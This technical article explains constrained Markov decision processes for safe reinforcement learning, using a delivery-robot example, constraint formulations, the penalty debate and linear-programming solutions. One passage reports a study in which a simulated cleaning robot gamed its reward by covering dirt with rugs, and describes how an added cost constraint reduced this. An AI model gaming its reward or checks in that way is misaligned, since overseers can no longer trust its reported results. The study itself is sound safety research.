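# Constrained Markov decision processes in safe reinforcement learning, and their limits when dynamics change

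## The constrained Markov decision process and its place in safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that yield a high total numerical reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some measure of harm low, both during and after learning. Researchers most often formulate this problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The goal in a CMDP is to find the behaviour with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost, the measure of harm, stays within a limit.

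### The Markov decision process

The CMDP extends an older model of sequential choice under uncertainty, the Markov decision process (MDP). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write an MDP as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of states the environment can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. These transition probabilities are the dynamics of the environment.
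- $r(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state, given by $P$, depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

In an invented example, a delivery robot starts each trip at a depot, where it chooses to go fast or slow. The trip ends in one of two states, "arrived" or "crashed", and the next trip starts with the robot in working order. A fast trip earns a reward of 10 and ends in a crash with probability 0.2. A slow trip earns 4 and ends in a crash with probability 0.02. The robot receives the reward for its speed whether or not it crashes, so the reward does not account for safety.

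A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. "Always go fast" is a policy. So is "toss a fair coin before every trip and go fast on heads", which is a randomized one. The value of a policy from a given state is the reward it earns on average from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{start in } s \,\big]$$

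Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over everything that can happen when the agent follows $\pi$.

The expected return $J(\pi)$ is the average of this value over the agent's possible starting states. Solving an MDP means finding a policy that maximizes $J(\pi)$.

Discounting keeps the sum finite. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 3.5, and a reward of 10 at every step forever adds up to $10/(1-0.9) = 100$. Without a discount, that sum would be infinite, and so would the sum for a reward of 4 at every step, leaving no way to rank the two. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, give the average reward per unit of time as an alternative. The robot example needs neither method if each trip is a separate episode with a single choice. The expected return per trip is then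 10 for always fast, 4 for always slow and 7 for the fair coin.

### Costs and limits

If reward is all that matters, the robot should always go fast. Its designer could subtract points for each crash, but would then have to decide how many points a crash is worth. A CMDP keeps the harm in a signal of its own and puts a ceiling on it. It adds to the MDP one or more cost functions $c^{(1)}, \dots, c^{(m)}$ and a limit $d_i$ for each, and the problem becomes

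$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c}^{(i)}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, c^{(i)}_0 + \gamma c^{(i)}_1 + \gamma^2 c^{(i)}_2 + \cdots \,\big] \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } m,$$

where $c^{(i)}_t$ is the amount of the $i$-th cost at step $t$.

The policies that meet every limit make up the feasible set. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that this set is not empty. This is not guaranteed, because the definition allows a designer to set limits that no policy can meet.

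For the robot, a crash costs 1, a safe arrival costs nothing, and the limit is 0.1 expected crashes per trip. Always fast has an expected cost of 0.2 and breaks the limit. Always slow has an expected cost of 0.02 and leaves most of the allowance unused. The fair coin comes to 0.11, just over. (The best policy does turn out to be a mixture of the two speeds, with a different coin.)

The right limit depends on how costs are added up. Suppose the robot's designer treats the trips as one endless run, with one trip per time step and $\gamma = 0.9$. All the totals grow tenfold, to 2 for the always-fast policy and 0.2 for the always-slow policy, so the matching limit rises from 0.1 to 1. If the designer left the limit at 0.1, even the always-slow policy would exceed it, and the feasible set would be empty.

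The limit also applies to an average over many runs, so a single run may exceed it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) contrasts this with stricter constraints, such as safety at every time step.

In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is best from every starting state, but in a CMDP the best policy can depend on where the agent is likely to start. Csaba Szepesvári shows this in a 2020 blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, with a two-state example in which only the first step counts and a second reward must not average below zero. From the left state, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn +1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. An agent that starts in the right state stays there and earns +1 on both.

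An agent that always starts on the left can therefore never move. If half of the starts are on the right, their surplus allows the agent to move on every left start. If three quarters are on the left, the best policy moves on one left start in three. The left state, the actions and their immediate rewards are the same in all three cases.

When the second reward represents safety, this means that harmless starting states can offset risky ones. Some definitions prevent this. For example, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) requires the expected cost to stay within the limit from every state. Under that rule, the agent in Szepesvári's example could never move from the left state, whatever the distribution of starting states.

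### From operations research to safe reinforcement learning

Feinberg and Shwartz trace MDPs to work in the 1940s and 1950s on inventory control, statistical testing and games. They write that most research until about the early 1980s concerned problems with a single objective. Dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, works well for such problems. It usually fails when one objective must be optimized under constraints on others, and linear programming and related methods are better suited to those problems.

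One early work on constraints, Derman and Veinott's *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972), gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost subject to constraints on how often the system visits each state-action pair. The standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), gave a unified treatment of a single controller with several engineering objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. Many of the problems came from telecommunications, such as choosing an alternative route when the direct one is unavailable (Altman, *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*). "Cost" in this work meant a delay or a lost message and had no special connection with danger.

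Safe reinforcement learning adopted the same mathematics but constrained harm instead of delay. The problem is also harder, because a learning agent typically does not know $P$ and has to find out by acting. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, contrasts the substantial older literature, on problems small or simple enough for tables and linear formulas, with the much newer work that trains neural networks on high-dimensional problems.

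The CMDP was at first one of several approaches to safe reinforcement learning. García and Fernández, in a 2015 survey that Kushwaha and colleagues summarise, grouped safety criteria into explicit constraints, worst-case guarantees, risk-sensitive measures such as the variance of the return, and other criteria. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI proposed standardising on constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, the problem of avoiding serious errors while still learning. In their paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they expected training to move from simulators to the real world, where such errors do damage. They also introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated control tasks for comparing algorithms. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates safe exploration with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents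 without having to experience them.

The CMDP has remained the standard formulation in safe reinforcement learning. Kushwaha and colleagues call it the prevalent formalism, though a survey devoted to CMDPs is not the most neutral source. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), a guide for engineers who run industrial processes, is better evidence because its main subject is not CMDPs. It describes the CMDP as "the standard theoretical framework".

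*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes the CMDP as the most widely adopted formulation, but judges its guarantees too weak for highly safety-critical settings. The paper proposes a rival approach called a shield, a component that checks each action and replaces the unsafe ones. *RECREG* (2026), another shielding paper, divides the field into methods that build safety into the learning objective, including CMDP methods, and methods that correct the agent's actions from outside. Most people state the problem as a CMDP, but there is much less agreement that solving the CMDP makes an agent safe enough. A large share of the algorithms called "provably safe" correct actions from outside.

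### Two senses of "stationary"

The word "stationary" describes policies in some sentences of this literature and environments in others, and the two properties are independent.

A stationary policy chooses actions based only on the current state, using the same rule at every step. Feinberg and Shwartz reach this definition by starting with a general policy, which may use a different rule at each step and base each choice on the whole history so far. A Markov policy considers only the current state, but its rule may still change between steps. Requiring the same rule at every step makes it stationary. They warn that authors disagree on whether the term "stationary policy" covers randomized rules. Here it does, so a robot that chooses its speed by tossing the same coin before every trip follows a stationary policy, even though its speed varies.

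An environment is stationary if its dynamics, rewards, costs and limits do not change over time. Tomashevskiy (2026) points out in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* that the MDP and the CMDP both assume a stationary environment, and that this assumption fails in most practical applications. The environment may change because of external causes, the agent's own actions, or both.

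If the floor gets wet, crashes become more likely at either speed, but the robot's rewards, the cost of 1 for a crash and the limit of 0.1 stay the same.

| Speed | Reward per trip | Crash probability, dry floor | Crash probability, wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

If the robot keeps tossing its old coin, it follows a stationary policy in a non-stationary environment. A robot that is still learning on a floor that never gets wet has a changing policy in a stationary environment. Altman proved that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has a stationary optimal policy if at least one policy can meet its limits. This result justifies searching for one fixed rule, but it assumes a stationary environment. If the floor can change, a rule that was optimal before the change may break the limit afterward.

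How a wet floor affects the model depends on two modelling choices. The first is how the designer defines the cost. If the cost is 1 for ending up in the state "crashed", the wet floor changes only the dynamics. If the cost is instead an average for each action, 0.2 for fast and 0.02 for slow, those averages become outdated when the dynamics change. The second choice is what the state includes. If the robot has a moisture sensor, and wet and dry spells alternate with fixed probabilities, "wet depot" and "dry depot" become two states of one larger, stationary CMDP. The robot in the example has no such sensor, so the dynamics change without any change in the state it observes.

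Coursey and colleagues represent change by adding a task index $\tau$ to the CMDP's dynamics $p^{(\tau)}$, rewards $r^{(\tau)}$, costs $\mathcal{C}^{(\tau)}$ and limits $d^{(\tau)}$. The result is a non-stationary CMDP, which is a sequence of ordinary CMDPs. For the robot, $\tau$ is either "dry" or "wet", and only $p^{(\tau)}$ differs between the two.

An agent in such a sequence may never be able to finish learning, whereas reinforcement learning is usually pictured as having an end point, such as mastering the game of Go. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) treat every agent as if it were searching through a set of possible behaviours. An agent stops learning if its search settles on one behaviour, and a reinforcement learning problem is continual if all of the best agents search forever.

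Coursey and colleagues adopt this idea but study a simpler case, in which tasks arrive one after another and the agent knows when each begins. The delivery robot is not told when a new task begins, and it can learn that the floor is wet only by crashing more often.

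## Writing a safety requirement as a constraint

A CMDP takes its costs and limits as given. In practice, a designer starts with a requirement such as "the robot should rarely crash" and has to decide what counts as a cost, over what period to add it up, and how much to allow.

### From a sentence to a cost and a limit

The simplest cost is 1 when something bad happens and 0 otherwise, like the delivery robot's cost for a crash. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for comparing algorithms, has costs of this kind for breaking a speed limit, leaving a permitted area or touching the ground with the wrong limb. Other costs in *CRAX* are graded. The cost for entering a hazard region can increase as the agent goes deeper, and the cost for rising above a height threshold increases as the agent gets higher.

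A graded cost carries more information, but a 0-or-1 cost makes the limit easier to interpret. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the average of a 0-or-1 cost over all steps is the fraction of steps on which the behaviour occurs, so the designer can write the limit as a rate, such as "in forbidden terrain at most 1% of the time". With other costs, it can be hard to guess a sensible limit. Roy and colleagues mention earlier researchers who first had to train an agent without constraints to see how much cost it accumulated.

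The designer also has to choose the period over which to add up the cost. Discounting gives less weight to late harm, as it does to late reward. A designer who finds that odd can add up the cost without a discount over an episode of fixed length. Suppose the delivery robot's episode is now a shift of ten trips, with a repair after every crash. The old limit of 0.1 crashes per trip becomes 1 per shift, which is looser because it restricts only the expected total. If the robot goes fast on four trips and slow on six, the expected number of crashes is $4 \times 0.2 + 6 \times 0.02 = 0.92$. This is within the shift limit, although the crash probability on each fast trip is twice the old per-trip limit.

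The limit is often a round number. For example, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step in Safety Gym and sets the limit at 20. If costs are never negative, a limit of zero on the average cost requires the cost to be zero with probability 1. *SB-TRPO* (2025) set the limit to zero in ten standard algorithms for this reason. The delivery robot could not meet such a limit, because even a slow trip sometimes ends in a crash.

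### The main kinds of constraint

Let $c_t$ be the cost at step $t$ and $C = \sum_t c_t$ the total for one episode, with discounting left out for simplicity. The main ways to constrain it are:

- **Expected cumulative cost**, the standard CMDP form: $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$.
- **Per-step cost**: $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t] \le d_t$ at every step $t$. A stricter version requires $c_t \le d_t$ with probability 1 at every step.
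- **Probability of a bad event**, also known as a chance constraint: $\mathbb{P}_\pi[\, s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \,] \le \delta$. Another version limits the probability of a large total, $\mathbb{P}_\pi[C > B] \le \delta$.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR)**, the average cost over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu} \Big\{ \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(C - \nu,\, 0)\big] \Big\} \le d$$

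- **A budget that holds on every run**: $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\, \sum_{k \le t} c_k \le B \text{ for every } t \,\big] = 1$.

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate an anytime constraint with a car whose cost is the fuel it burns and whose budget is the size of its tank. Refuelling is a negative cost. The budget has to hold at every moment, because a car that runs out of fuel can't reach the next petrol station. If costs are never negative, checking the total at the end is enough.

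### What an expected-cost limit permits

Suppose each episode has 1,000 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 25. A steady policy has exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode, equally likely to fall anywhere in it. An erratic policy has no unsafe steps in 39 episodes out of 40, but is unsafe at all 1,000 steps of the other one. Both policies have an expected cost of 25, so both meet the limit.

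| Constraint | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total at most 25 | 25 (passes) | 25 (passes) |
| Expected cost at each step at most 0.025 | 0.025 (passes) | 0.025 (passes) |
| Probability of any unsafe step at most 0.05 | 1 (fails) | 0.025 (passes) |
| Probability of a total above 25 at most 0.05 | 0 (passes) | 0.025 (passes) |
| Average over the worst 5% of episodes at most 25 | 25 (passes) | 500 (fails) |
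| Total at most 25 in every episode | 25 (passes) | 1,000 (fails) |

Constraining each step separately does not rule out the erratic policy if the constraint is still on an average. The chance constraints do not rule it out either, because they limit how often things go wrong but not how badly. The steady policy even violates one of the chance constraints that the erratic policy satisfies.

Expected cost is the right measure when each unsafe step only adds a little wear to a gearbox, because the two policies then do equal damage. It is the wrong measure when 1,000 unsafe steps in a row would wreck the robot. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) criticise expected-cost limits for treating rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, and propose measuring the expected length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. This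 measure separates the erratic policy from one with 25 scattered unsafe steps. But it is still an average, so a policy with one unbroken run of 25 in every episode would score the same as the erratic policy.

An agent may also exceed an expected-cost limit during training. Wachi, Shen and Sui note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that algorithms for cumulative constraints usually aim to meet them only once training has converged. Algorithms that aim for safety during training typically use per-step constraints that must hold with probability 1.

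### Converting one kind into another

Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations, which cover the kinds of constraint above except CVaR, and work out which ones can be converted into others. The easiest conversion turns "avoid these states" into a cumulative cost by assigning a cost of 1 to every step in an unsafe state.

Turning a cumulative limit into per-step limits takes more work. Their device is the remaining budget,

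$$\eta_t = \gamma^{-t} \Big( d - \sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k \Big),$$

which is what the agent has left to spend at step $t$, rescaled for the discount. As long as costs are never negative, the total stays within $d$ exactly when each step costs no more than what is left. With no discount and a budget of 25, an agent that has had 20 unsafe steps can afford five more.

The agent can keep this tally during a run if the budget must hold with probability 1. Under an expected-cost limit, the threshold at each step is the average of $\eta_t$ over the policy's runs, so it depends on the policy. A designer therefore cannot specify the per-step limits in advance, which makes the conversion more useful for proving theorems than for restating a requirement.

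A chance constraint can only be approximated by a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. The limit is conservative because the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number. For example, suppose a robot that always goes slow has a 2% chance of crashing on each trip. Over a ten-trip shift, its expected number of crashes is 0.2, and its probability of at least one crash is $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.183$. The robot satisfies a chance constraint that allows crashes in 19% of shifts, but it violates the substitute limit of 0.19 expected crashes.

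The survey gives no general conversion between constraints on averages and constraints that hold with probability 1. McMahan and Zhu show that when a budget must hold in every run, a policy that is optimal under an expected-cost or chance constraint can exceed it by an arbitrarily large amount. They also show that lowering the expected-cost limit until the budget holds can sacrifice an arbitrarily large amount of reward.

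### The computational price of stricter constraints

Algorithms can efficiently find the best policy under limits on expected cost, provided that the policy may randomize. The problem is much harder when every run must stay within a budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that this version is NP-complete, even with one state, two actions and no randomness, so no algorithm can solve all cases in polynomial time unless P = NP.

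The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. For example, a robot might receive a series of delivery requests and accept or decline each one. Each delivery has a value and uses some battery charge, and the robot must never run out of charge. Choosing the best deliveries is the knapsack problem. With two budgets, such as charge and time, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard in general.

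The best achievable reward can also drop suddenly. If the battery holds 10 units of charge and the only valuable delivery needs 10, the robot can make it, but if the delivery needs 10.01, the robot earns no reward. Under an expected-cost limit, it could still accept the delivery with a probability just below 1.

These are worst cases, and many practical budgets are easier to handle. McMahan and Zhu add the cost so far to the state, remove every action that might exceed the budget, and solve the result as an ordinary MDP. This is efficient when the costs need only a few digits. For example, a robot that counts crashes over ten trips has at most eleven totals to track.

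Allowing a policy to go slightly over budget also makes the problem easier. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose policy achieves at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget, but may exceed the budget by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The algorithm handles expected-cost, chance and every-run constraints, and mixtures of them, if the number of constraints is fixed. For chance constraints, the probability of going over budget may also exceed its limit by $\varepsilon$. This was the first such result for chance constraints, which researchers had studied for over a decade.

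Some budgets, such as the capacity of a fuel tank, cannot be exceeded even by $\varepsilon$. In that case, the designer can give the algorithm a budget of $B - \varepsilon$, so that the policy stays within $B$. But the guarantee on reward is then relative to the best policy for the smaller budget, which may earn much less than the best policy for $B$.

### Why not subtract a penalty?

Instead of setting a limit, a designer could subtract a penalty $w$ from the reward for each unit of cost. The result is an ordinary MDP, which any standard algorithm can handle. If the harm has a known price, such as a repair bill, a penalty is probably the better model. It also keeps rewarding further reductions in harm, whereas a constrained agent has no reason to go below the limit.

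Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, accept penalties for soft preferences but argue against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. One of their arguments is that a penalty sets how heavily harm counts against reward, but the resulting level of harm has to be found by trial and error. In one example, they needed seven training runs to find a penalty that set about half of a neural network's parameters to zero, which a constrained method can do in one run.

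Finding penalty weights that work gets harder when there are several requirements. Roy and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal in a game-like arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping their energy from running out 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. Only 2 of the 49 combinations for the first two requirements produced an agent that met both and still did the main task well, and none of the 343 combinations for all three requirements succeeded. A finer or better-designed search might have found some that worked, but testing each combination took a full training run.

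Ramirez and colleagues also worry about accountability, because weakening a penalty can look like routine tuning. With a penalty of 40 per crash, a slow trip by the delivery robot is worth $4 - 0.8 = 3.2$ and a fast one $10 - 8 = 2$, so the robot always goes slow. With a penalty of 30, the values are 3.4 and 4, so it always goes fast and crashes ten times as often. That increase isn't apparent from the change in the penalty, but it would be obvious if someone raised a limit from 0.02 to 0.2 crashes per trip.

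### The reward hypothesis

A broader argument for penalties starts from the reward hypothesis, proposed by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. It states that any goal can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. If that is right, any safety requirement can be expressed as a reward function, and constraints are only a convenience.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári argues that a CMDP cannot in general be rewritten as an MDP with the same states and actions. An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomizes, but in some CMDPs every optimal policy randomizes. A fixed penalty can also fail to single out the best policy. He still recommends that researchers work on simpler problems first, because single-reward methods can solve CMDPs if the algorithm keeps adjusting the weights on the reward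 and the constraints.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives five axioms that a goal must satisfy for the reward hypothesis to hold: the four classical axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and one about how preferences carry over time. Constrained goals can violate the classical axiom of independence, which states that if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

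Bowling and colleagues use an invented environment with four possible histories, but the delivery robot can illustrate the same preference reversal. Under a limit of 0.1 crashes per trip, always slow is better than always fast, which breaks the limit. Replacing 60% of the trips under each policy with slow trips leaves always slow unchanged, with a reward of 4. Always fast becomes 40% fast, with a reward of 6.4 and 0.092 crashes per trip, so it now meets the limit and is preferred for its higher reward.

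A defender of the hypothesis can reply that this reversal is a reason to distrust the constraint. A crash on a fast trip is just as harmful when other trips are slow, so a designer who cared about each crash equally would assign the same penalty to every one and would never show this reversal. But a regulator or an insurer may set the limit, and the designer then has to meet it whether or not it reflects rational preferences.

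In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), Skalse and Abate argue against the hypothesis for tasks defined as a ranking of all policies, from worst to best. In a constrained task, policies that miss the threshold rank by how close they come to it, and policies that reach it rank by reward. They prove that no single reward based on the current state and action reproduces this ranking, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

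However, if the task is only to produce one particular policy that is stationary and does not randomize, a suitable reward always exists. They prefer the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. The easier test would not help with the delivery robot anyway, because its best policy mixes speeds.

Szepesvári's result and Skalse and Abate's both assume fixed states and actions. McMahan and Zhu's method for budgets that must hold in every run adds the cost so far to the state, after which an ordinary reward is enough. So the hypothesis holds more widely if the designer can change the state as well as the reward. Most designers can choose between a penalty and a constraint based on which number they know. They can use a penalty if they know how much reward to subtract for a crash, but if they only know how many crashes are tolerable, they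 can set that limit directly as a constraint.

### Signs of a badly written constraint

**The cost may not measure the harm.** In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning robot on a reward from a sensor that counted clean-looking cells. The robot covered some of the dirt with rugs and scored 23 out of a possible 24 without delivering any dirt to the bin.

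Osei then added a cost of 1 each time the agent covered dirt with a rug and 1 if it ended an episode holding undelivered dirt. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. A cost that counted only rugs would have missed the trick of holding on to dirt, and the new agent did finish the test run with one undelivered piece. The cost doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the agent also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, its performance slid back after new data overwrote those demonstrations.

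A designer can look for such gaps before training by writing a policy that causes the harm and checking whether the cost goes up. Osei ran a similar check on the sensor reward. A hand-written policy that only hid dirt averaged a reward of 24.0, compared with 23.9 for one that actually cleaned it.

**No policy can meet the limit.** With a single constraint, Szepesvári's test is to ignore the reward and optimize the constrained quantity alone. If the best result still breaks the limit, the problem has no solution. The delivery robot's lowest possible crash rate on a dry floor is 0.02 per trip, so it cannot meet a limit of 0.01. Several constraints must be checked together. The robot can make half its trips fast to stay on schedule, or keep to 0.1 crashes per trip, but not both, because going fast half the time leads to 0.11 crashes per trip.

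**The limit suits only one set of conditions.** A limit of 0.03 crashes per trip is achievable on a dry floor but not on a wet one, where even the slowest policy crashes on 0.05 of its trips. Limits based on the behaviour of an unconstrained agent are especially sensitive to the conditions in which that behaviour is measured. If the designer allows half the crashes of a robot that always goes fast, the limit is 0.1 when those crashes are measured on a dry floor and 0.25 when they are measured on a wet one. Some formulations let the limit vary, and Wachi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that changes during a drive. Unlike a driver who can read the signs, the delivery robot cannot tell which limit applies, because it has no sensor to detect a wet floor.

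## Solving the problem exactly when the model is known

If a designer knows the transition probabilities, rewards, costs and limits, a standard optimization routine can find the best policy exactly. The delivery robot's problem is small enough to solve by hand. Let $f$ be the fraction of trips on which the robot goes fast. On a dry floor, its average reward per trip is $10f + 4(1-f) = 4 + 6f$, and its crash rate is $0.2f + 0.02(1-f) = 0.02 + 0.18f$. The reward rises with $f$, so the robot should go fast as often as the crash limit of 0.1 allows. Solving $0.02 + 0.18f = 0.1$ gives $f = 4/9$, so the best policy goes fast on 4 trips in 9 and earns an average reward of about 6.67 per trip.

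This was easy because reward and crash rate are both linear in $f$. But when an agent makes several choices in a row, the chance of reaching a late state is a product of the probabilities of the earlier choices, so the expected reward is generally not linear in those probabilities. The standard solution is to solve instead for how often the agent takes each action in each state.

### Occupancy measures

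The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ assigns a number to every state-action pair:

$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \Pr_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The sum is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ makes the values for all state-action pairs add up to 1, so $x(s,a)$ is the share of the agent's discounted time spent taking action $a$ in state $s$.

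The average reward at step $t$ is the sum of $\Pr_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a)\, r(s,a)$ over all pairs. Weighting each step by $\gamma^t$ and adding up the steps gives the expected return, and the same argument works for each cost:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad J_c^{(i)}(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c^{(i)}(s,a)$$

Both are linear in $x$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is easy to leave out, and Kushwaha and colleagues omit it from their version, which changes the meaning of the limit. For the robot that makes endless trips with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a limit of 1, the omission would make the limit ten times looser and allow the robot to go fast on every trip.

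### The linear program

A linear program maximizes a linear function of some unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. With $\mu(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$, the CMDP becomes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x} \quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, x(s,a) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_{s,a} c^{(i)}(s,a)\, x(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\, d_i && \text{for every cost } i, \\
& \sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a') && \text{for every state } s, \\
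& x(s,a) \ge 0 && \text{for every pair } (s,a).
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is the expected return, up to a constant factor. The second line applies the cost limits. The third line contains the flow equations, one for each state. The left side is the share of time the agent spends in $s$, and the right side accounts for the agent either starting in $s$ or arriving from a state $s'$ after taking some action $a'$. The last line prevents visit frequencies from being negative.

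Without the flow equations, the program could assign all the agent's time to the most rewarding action, even in a state the agent can never reach. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note that $x$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it is non-negative and satisfies the flow equations.

To recover that policy, divide the time spent on each action by the total time in the state:

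$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}$$

If the total is zero, the agent never visits the state, and any action will do.

Szepesvári's two-state example shows the whole procedure. The main and second rewards are 0 and 0 for staying on the left, +1 and −1 for moving right, and +1 and +1 for each step on the right, and the second total must not be negative. Ding and colleagues work out a version in which $\gamma = 1/4$ and the agent starts on the left with probability 7/9. The flow equations are

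$$x_{\text{stay}} + x_{\text{move}} = \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{7}{9} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,x_{\text{stay}}, \qquad x_{\text{right}} = \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{9} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,(x_{\text{move}} + x_{\text{right}}).$$

The constraint is $x_{\text{right}} \ge x_{\text{move}}$. The second equation simplifies to $x_{\text{right}} = \frac{2}{9} + \frac{1}{3}x_{\text{move}}$, so the constraint holds when $x_{\text{move}}$ is at most 1/3. The reward increases with $x_{\text{move}}$, so the best choice is 1/3, which makes the other two unknowns 1/3 as well. In the left state, the agent therefore stays half the time and moves half the time.

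The program has one unknown for each state-action pair, so it is practical only for problems of moderate size. A robot with camera input has far too many possible states. In 2020, Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* listed as an open question whether there is a strongly polynomial algorithm for finite CMDPs with a fixed discount factor. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm depends on the size of the problem but not on how many digits the numbers have. In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programming. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* describes it as one of two results that solve the big open problems in optimization. Since a finite CMDP is a linear program, the answer to Szepesvári's question is yes.

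### Why the dynamics must stay fixed

The transition probabilities enter the program through the flow equations. To see this for the robot, treat each trip as its own episode without a discount, and treat "crashed" as a state. On a dry floor, the flow equation for that state is

$$x(\text{crashed}) = 0.2\, x(\text{fast}) + 0.02\, x(\text{slow}).$$

On a wet floor, the coefficients become 0.5 and 0.05. The limit then requires $0.05 + 0.45f \le 0.1$, so the robot can go fast on at most 1 trip in 9.

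| Floor | Best share of fast trips | Average reward | Crashes per trip | Best reward without randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 4/9 | 6.67 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Wet | 1/9 | 4.67 | 0.1 | 4 |

Each solution is exact for its own floor. If the floor gets wet partway through a run, neither equation is right, because fast trips have a coefficient of 0.2 before the change and 0.5 after it, but $x(\text{fast})$ combines them.

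A designer who knows when the change will come can get around this by using separate unknowns for each step. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives flow equations of this kind for episodes of fixed length, with a different set of transition probabilities at each step. Suppose the robot works a ten-trip shift with a limit of 1 expected crash, and a cleaner always mops the floor after the fifth trip. Going fast earns 6 more than going slow on either floor, but it adds 0.18 expected crashes on a dry floor and 0.45 on a wet one. The best plan is therefore to go fast on about 72% of the dry trips, which reaches the crash limit, and always go slow after the mopping. This earns a total reward of 61.7, compared with 56.7 from using each floor's own best policy.

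If the designer does not know the transition probabilities, $P$ and $x$ are both unknown. The flow equations multiply them together, so the program is no longer linear. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that planning for a range of possible dynamics leads to bilinear problems, which contain such products, or to heuristic algorithms with only local convergence guarantees.

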